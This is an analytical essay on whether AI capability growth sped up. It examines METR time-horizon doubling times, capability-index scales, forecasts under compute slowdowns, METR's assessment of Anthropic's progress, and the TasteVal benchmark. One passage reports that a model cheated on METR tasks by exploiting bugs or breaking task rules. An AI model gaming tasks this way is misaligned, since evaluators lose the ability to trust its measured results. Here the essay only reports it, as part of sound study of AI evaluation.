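| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

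On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so no single conversion factor can translate horizons from one suite to the other. Based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, the horizon doubles every 188 days on the old suite and every 148 days on the new one. The models and release dates are the same, so none of this difference can reflect faster progress. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 narrows the gap, with doubling times of 172 days on the old suite and 151 days on the new one.

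Converting METR's fitted doubling times into doublings per year shows how much of the speed-up came with the new tasks:

| Models since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.9 | 1.9 (partly old data) |
| 2023 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

On the new suite, the rate since 2024 is 2.3 doublings a year higher than the long-run rate. On the old suite, the difference was already 1.5, so about two thirds of the apparent increase comes from the later starting year and a third from the change of tasks. For the rate since 2023, over 60% of the increase comes from the new tasks. These shares are approximate, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and the two fits use different sets of models.

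METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move made little difference to the measured horizons. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had horizons of 6, 56 and 116 minutes under Vivaria and 5, 57 and 119 minutes under Inspect.

METR considers the new tasks better overall, but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity. If they are better, 131 days may well be a better estimate of the doubling time since 2023 than 165 days, but the fall from 165 to 131 is not an acceleration in progress.

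### The join before 2023 and the March correction

METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, because doing so would have required major changes to the software that gives models their tools. Its 196-day figure for the new suite comes from a series that combines the old estimates for these three models with new estimates for the others.

Stitching the old and new suites together removes some of the growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4's horizon was 11 times as long on the old suite but is only 7 times as long in the stitched series. This makes growth look slower just before 2023. The new suite also makes growth look faster after 2023, so the combined graph bends more sharply than a graph of either suite alone would. METR found that the stitched series fits a straight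 line slightly less well than the old one.

In March 2026, according to its update log, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that pulls a fitted curve towards default values. The penalty has the most influence when data is sparse, as with models that fail few tasks. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

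The January doubling times predate this correction. At one doubling every 89 days, there are 6.3 doublings in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering the last value by 20% removes about 0.3 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 94 days, so the correction explains very little of the gap between 89 and 196 days.

### How few tasks the recent estimates depend on

The old suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that frontier models' horizons passed through during most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was just under an hour. It solved none of the roughly six tasks that took two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, so the estimate depended heavily on one narrow skill.

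The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. The times for the rest are estimates. Kwa argues in his note for METR that errors in these estimates barely affect the long-run slope, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

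As a rough calculation, suppose METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, making Claude Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as it should be. Halving that horizon raises the doubling time since May 2024 from 89 to 106 days, or 19%, but raises the doubling time since GPT-2 from 196 to 213 days, or only 9%. The published intervals come from resampling tasks and runs, which cannot reveal an error that most of the long tasks share.

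### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) says even the new suite is nearly saturated. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or "just a statistical artifact".

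In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would pass 16 hours in mid-March if it doubled every 89 days, and in late April if it doubled every 196 days. METR's task suite therefore could not show which rate continued through the rest of 2026.

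METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking the rules of a task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models did worse at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the results useful.

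Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons, but it also changes the test again. A doubling time from the November tasks is comparable with the earlier 89 days only if METR has run enough of the same models on both suites. Newsroom America also misstates the doubling time in the original plot as four months, when the plot showed seven.

### The case for each rate

Kwa defends the long-run trend even though he notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. In his note for METR, he says the most important numbers to estimate are the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date it implied for a 167-hour horizon, 2030. He considers the horizon of any particular model much less important.

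He mainly argues that a long series can tolerate large errors. He writes that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from only GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be 163 days with the half-second horizon and 196 days with the three-second one. A fit to all the models would change less, and even 163 days is far from 89. However, this shows only that the average rate since 2019 is reliable, not that the rate stayed constant.

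The evidence for the recent rate begins with METR's original paper from March 2025, in which the 2024 and 2025 models alone implied a doubling every three to five months, although there were only six of them. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old suite, the 196-day doubling time predicts a horizon of 147 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and a four-month doubling time predicts 264. METR measured 289 minutes, which is closer to the four-month prediction.

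This result favours the faster rate but does not exclude the slower one, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On the new suite, the slower rate predicts 158 minutes, just below the interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Neither interval includes the uncertainty in the starting value. Even so, the evidence for faster growth is better than it was in March 2025, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

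In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that the best model would reach by the end of 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and by her calculation the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. An 89-day doubling time would have given about 115 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, half her median. Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

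Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's trend overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research. He reports that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended trend predicts. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a long-run rate. OpenAI's mix of tasks also differs from METR's, so growth could be slower on OpenAI's tasks even if METR's estimates are correct for its own.

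### A sigmoid instead of an exponential

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit a plateau as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to data on 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster until an inflection point and then levels off. They dated the inflection to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

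The date depends on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which measures errors as ratios, but Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons in minutes. Predicting 20 seconds instead of 2 for GPT-2 adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10-minute error on GPT-5 adds 100. The early models have almost no influence, so they in effect fitted the sigmoid to a short recent window.

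With errors measured in minutes, the sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has one of 340, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes respectively. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes. They also tested each curve on the same data used to fit it.

A sigmoid reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. METR's old suite gives horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the fitted curve must level off at roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already been measured at 4.8 hours, though its interval extends well below the plateau. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new suite. If the plateau were 55% higher on the new suite, as GPT-5's horizon is, it would still be about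 5.4 hours. The simple sigmoid was therefore probably wrong by the time it appeared.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, in which ability is a product of the base model's quality and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁·b(d)·[1 + γ₂·r(d)]

Here d is the release date, b and r are separate sigmoids, and r applies only to models trained to reason. The inflection point for base models is in November 2024, and the one for reasoning is in June 2026. The product of such curves can look exponential for years, because a new technology starts to grow as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology reaches its limit, so continued exponential growth would need new breakthroughs.

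This second model is harder to reject because its forecasts match METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flatten only afterwards, when horizons were too long for the suite to measure. Ge and colleagues present it as a plausible alternative and concede that the data cannot rule out either kind of curve.

In response to proposals to use logistic curves (another name for this kind of sigmoid), METR says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the plateau. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it also means that a good exponential fit provides little evidence about when growth might end.

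### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, look for the end of the trend in its cause instead of in the shape of the curve. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also use compute, but improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better:

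Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the return to more experiments. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency must grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.

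If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, everything on the right of the first equation then depends on one growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues add the observation that compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm. If compute had been growing 4x a year and slowed to 2x, its logarithm would grow half as fast, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from 196 to 392 days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would then reach 167 hours in March 2030 instead of February 2028.

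Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within each family. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In their main estimate, ten times the training compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. They don't consider the result decisive, because the largest models fell somewhat below the line and the comparison covers only two families.

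They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, models can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the wait falls in the slow period. There are hints of diminishing returns to compute among the largest models. If returns do diminish, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

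The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, so in the model AI systems can't greatly speed up AI research without more compute. Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November 2026 found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

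Recent data conflict more directly with the assumption of steady growth. Even on the old suite, horizons doubled 3.4 times a year after 2024, compared with 1.9 times a year over the whole series. Under the model, that increase would require compute growth to have risen by about 80% in logarithmic terms, for example from 4x to 12x a year. Epoch AI's estimates show no such rise. Either the recent rate overstates progress, or progress sped up because of something besides the amount of compute, such as the new training methods for reasoning models.

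The higher starting point also changes the forecast. From 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work by early 2028, even if it doubled only every 196 days. OpenAI's projected slowdown begins at about that time, so most of the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour. At the same rate, it would reach a month in early 2030, so a slowdown in 2028 could still delay that milestone by years.

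## Tests for a recent speed-up in capability indices

METR's tasks could not measure how fast time horizons grew beyond 16 hours, so the debate about whether AI progress sped up in 2026 relies largely on indices that combine many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Researchers can extend such an index by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. However, its scores have no natural unit, and a change in how researchers calculate them can look like a change in the models' capabilities.

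### From benchmark results to points

The ECI uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have answered different exam questions. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it places models and benchmarks on one scale and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. Epoch AI gives a standard version of the equation for a related index of mathematical ability:

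p = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, θ is its ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply p depends on the gap between θ and b. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time.

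METR's time-horizon curve uses the same equation as the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. A steady yearly gain in ECI points should therefore go with exponential growth in the time horizon. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while the ECI infers it from the models' results.

The predicted results stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and every difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every a is halved. The data therefore determine neither the zero of the scale nor the size of a point. Epoch AI fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain of 20 points is twice a gain of 10, and the ratio of two slopes is the same whichever two models serve as anchors. But a model at 156 is not 20% better than one at 130, because the zero is arbitrary.

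Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, came out too high because Anthropic gave 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. The mistake doesn't affect a ratio of slopes.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the scores, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Suppose another equation fitted the results equally well but stretched every gap above 150 by half. A steady 15 points a year would become 22.5 once the best models passed 150, so the change of equation alone would make progress appear to speed up.

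### Refits and measurement error

Adding a model or benchmark means re-estimating all the abilities and difficulties, which can change old scores. Suppose the first fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 raw units, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3. The ECI scale fixes the first two at 130 and 150, so the newer model scores 160. After more benchmarks enter the fit, GPT-5 comes out at 2.5 and the newer model at 3.5, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still at 0. Each raw unit now equals 8 points instead of 10, so the newer model's score falls to 158 even if nobody has retested it. The gain after GPT-5 has shrunk by a fifth, from 10 points to 8, while the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is still 20.

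The scores of the newest models are the most likely to change, because these models have few results on benchmarks also run on older models. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores, because the notes on the ECI describe the overlap with Epoch AI's public data as sparse.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, shows how this can mislead. Todd reported that its estimated ECI score was on trend, but that its AECI score represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to the ECI scale for comparison with other companies' models, so they were not independent measurements.

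The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model from November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points. At 15 points a year, that is less than two months of progress, whereas the scatter in the earlier worked example on training compute equalled eight months of growth.

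Short windows are therefore more informative here. If six record-setting models appear each year and their scores scatter by 2 points, a test with 80% power would take about eight months to detect a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year, and nearly two years to detect a rise from 15 to 18. Both figures are optimistic, because real differences in quality between models add to the scatter from measurement error, and an error in the scale affects many models at once.

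### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the slope rising by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

The ECI date is about five months too early for that explanation, but a jump in scores could account for the difference. If reasoning models brought a jump of 3 points in September 2024 and also raised the slope by 7 points a year, the new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. A fit that forces the lines to meet would therefore tend to put the kink before the real break.

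In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI allowed for such a jump. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, its index of mathematical ability, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Equation or rule | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope |
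| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to earlier models and testing its predictions for later ones. The first training window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose forecasts of the following six months as its main test before comparing the results. It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

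Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of each dataset. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the record a value for every day, either by holding it flat between releases or by drawing a straight line between them. Interpolation prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. To test how stable each ranking was, Epoch AI dropped one model or a tenth of the days at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials.

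The main conclusions held in all four versions. Across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The forecasts differ greatly after a few years, because the reasoning line stays straight while the hyperbolic curve eventually becomes vertical.

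This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but the advantage of the separate lines has been tested over only a short period. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, and fitting a line takes at least two of them, so there was time for only two or three non-overlapping six-month forecasts before April 2026. Epoch AI also knew by then that reasoning models had been important, which helped it choose where to split the data.

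The three measures that showed a speed-up are not fully independent either, because all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The essay on capability scales adds that people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so a shared flaw in measurement could produce the same break in both the ECI and the time horizon. Epoch AI also used METR's newer task suite. For the same models, growth since 2023 looks faster on that suite than on the old one.

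On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not emphasised this setting. Epoch AI suggested that this might be why progress did not speed up. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain and the test had little power to detect a break. The result is therefore only weak evidence that progress on WeirdML did not speed up, though it is a reason not to assume that all abilities sped up.

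### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A more recent claimed speed-up concerned a single company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November.

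METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart shows the scores rising by 29 points a year since then (*dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026), so the ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. METR also concluded that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

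The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a ratio of 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it included new unreleased models.

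These extra models add less information than the same number of independent models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the errors within each pair are probably similar, and an analysis that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval.

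METR's analysis choices mattered more than the published interval implies. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. A low starting rate would exaggerate the speed-up. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points would be a rise of 45%, not 90%. Overall, METR therefore judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

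Naam objects to METR's trend and, on the same grounds, to forecasts that convert ECI scores into time horizons. The limit to well-specified tasks means that he and METR can both be right, since a company's models can improve faster on tasks with checkable answers than on the rest.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The cause matters for forecasts because a speed-up caused by AI could continue to strengthen as the models improve.

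But Anthropic's redactions keep most of the key evidence from readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages, and thinks the public version implies that the redacted case was stronger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

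The public evidence about the cause of the speed-up is weak. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR gave these informal polls very little weight, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Research also needs compute for experiments. Todd calculated that raising researchers' productivity 1.6-fold would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, and cited an Anthropic estimate that even a fourfold rise in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

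Despite these doubts, the estimate already affects safety decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed.

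### A jump that looks like a steeper slope

Soon after the release of Mythos, Todd offered several possible explanations for its high score. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a period of slow progress. Anthropic could also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Such an increase would bring some future progress forward, but Anthropic could not repeat it with every model.

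Connected lines cannot represent a jump, so they turn it into a slope. Suppose progress continues at its old rate but every score after the kink is J points higher. If a long earlier series fixes the old line, the new line has to start on it and can only add c points a year. Over T years, least squares chooses

c = J·(T²/2) / (T³/3) = 1.5J/T

The numerator is the sum of the extra heights, each multiplied by its distance from the kink, and the denominator is the sum of the squared distances. A jump of 9 points followed by one year of data adds 13.5 points a year to the estimated growth rate, which appears to rise from 15 to 28.5 points a year although the real rate never changed.

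The formula assumes that the analyst already knows the old line. If the same fit must also estimate that line from 19 months of data (roughly March 2024 to October 2025), the jump tilts both lines, and its timing matters. The table shows what a connected fit would give for evenly spaced models if the series had a 9-point jump but otherwise grew by 15 points a year.

| Old line | Date of the jump | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
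|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | At the kink | 15.0 | 28.5 | 1.9 |
| Known | Six months after the kink | 15.0 | 25.1 | 1.7 |
| Estimated from 19 months | At the kink | 18.3 | 23.3 | 1.3 |
| Estimated from 19 months | Six months after the kink | 14.2 | 26.4 | 1.9 |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's case, because Mythos appeared about six months after October 2025. The size of its jump is uncertain. Todd's figure of six months of progress in two months amounts to about 5 extra points at the old rate, while Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies at least 7.5. Jumps of those sizes would produce ratios of about 1.5 and 1.7, so a jump alone could account for much of METR's 1.9. Even the smaller ratio is close to the bottom of METR's interval.

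The later, unreleased models scored higher than they would have if growth had returned to its old rate after Mythos, which is evidence against a jump alone. thezvi accepts that someone could argue for a single step at Mythos from the public models alone, but says the internal models rule it out. dprkay reached a similar view by fitting a jump and a new slope together. This fit matched METR's chart well, with growth after Mythos at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times when the new slope started ten weeks later.

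dprkay also drew a line that left out Mythos models altogether, and it rose by 34.8 points a year. This supports a real change in slope, but it may partly reflect Anthropic using Mythos to train its smaller Opus models. The Opus line would soon overtake the Mythos line if both continued, so at least one of the slopes has to change.

METR's statement about compute leaves open whether compute could have caused a jump. dprkay first read it as ruling this out, then noticed that it might mean only that compute was not doubling faster than before. Training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps, as it did with the record-setting runs in earlier sections.

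The choice of fit has a large effect on forecasts. Starting from the same current level, with an earlier rate of 15.3 points a year:

| Interpretation | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old slope | 15 points | 31 points |
| Jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 points | 50 points |
| No jump, slope 1.9 times as steep | 29 points | 58 points |

Scores from new models should soon show whether the first or the third forecast is more accurate. After six months the two differ by about 7 points, as much as the full width of the interval for Gemini 3 Pro. The second and third differ by only 2 points then, so it will take much longer to tell whether the slope rose by 63% or by 90%.

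### Two companies, two dates

Even if Anthropic's slope really doubled, the cause may not be new. In a reply to METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI records by company. The industry-wide break in 2024 was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no break that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, in both Epoch AI's ordinary index and the AECI.

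As nostalgebraist points out, the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, which it should be if the arrival of reasoning models doubled the industry's speed in 2024 and AI assistance doubled it again in 2025. Each company's rate doubled once, at a different time. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and METR measured the delayed effect of the same advance.

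This reading could also explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Progress in their models had already sped up before October 2025, so adding them raises the earlier slope without raising the later one. METR's view is partly compatible with this reading, since METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But the two differ about the present, because METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI.

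A delayed advance in training would raise Anthropic's slope once, while AI that improves its own development could raise it repeatedly. One year of data after the break can hardly distinguish the two. dprkay suspects that growth was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but thinks the whole pattern might be noise.

### TasteVal and the choice of score

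A break in late 2025 also appears in a test of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked 20 models from 2023 to 2026 to design experiments for eight problems in AI research. To separate judgment from programming skill, the tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. *TasteVal* also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

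The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Up to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. From then on it doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. Annual growth therefore rose from 1.8x to 16x, or to 5.3x if the doubling time was 5.0 months. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

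When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared final scores and ignored the compute used, the speed-up disappeared, and scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures can be correct, because further experiments near the end of a run often improve the score only slightly. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that reaches only 95% of that score by hour 40 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches the full score at hour 40 has a multiplier of 1, so the multiplier doubles while the final score rises by only about 5%.

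The compute multiplier also has a lower limit, which may affect the earlier slope. Every run that scores below the expert's first submission on a problem gets the same value, so the comparison cannot distinguish weak models from very weak ones. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this effect by comparing each model with whichever of three references was closest in date: GPT-4, the human baseline (which they dated to the release of Claude Opus 4.8), or Claude Opus 5.0. They then converted the results to a common scale.

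The multiplier therefore joins two series, one measured against GPT-4 and the other against a human baseline. The switch falls in about late 2024, a year before the break, so it is unlikely to have caused the break itself. But models from 2025 were measured directly against the human baseline. If many of their runs fell below its lower limit, the multiplier would have missed real improvement that year, and the change in growth after December would look sharper than it was.

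Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when AI might automate its own development. Doing so assumes that the rate also holds for research at the leading companies. The model's probability that better research judgment alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It extrapolates from less than a year of growth on eight problems, chosen for quick feedback and easily checked results, and it uses the measure that sped up instead of the one that didn't.
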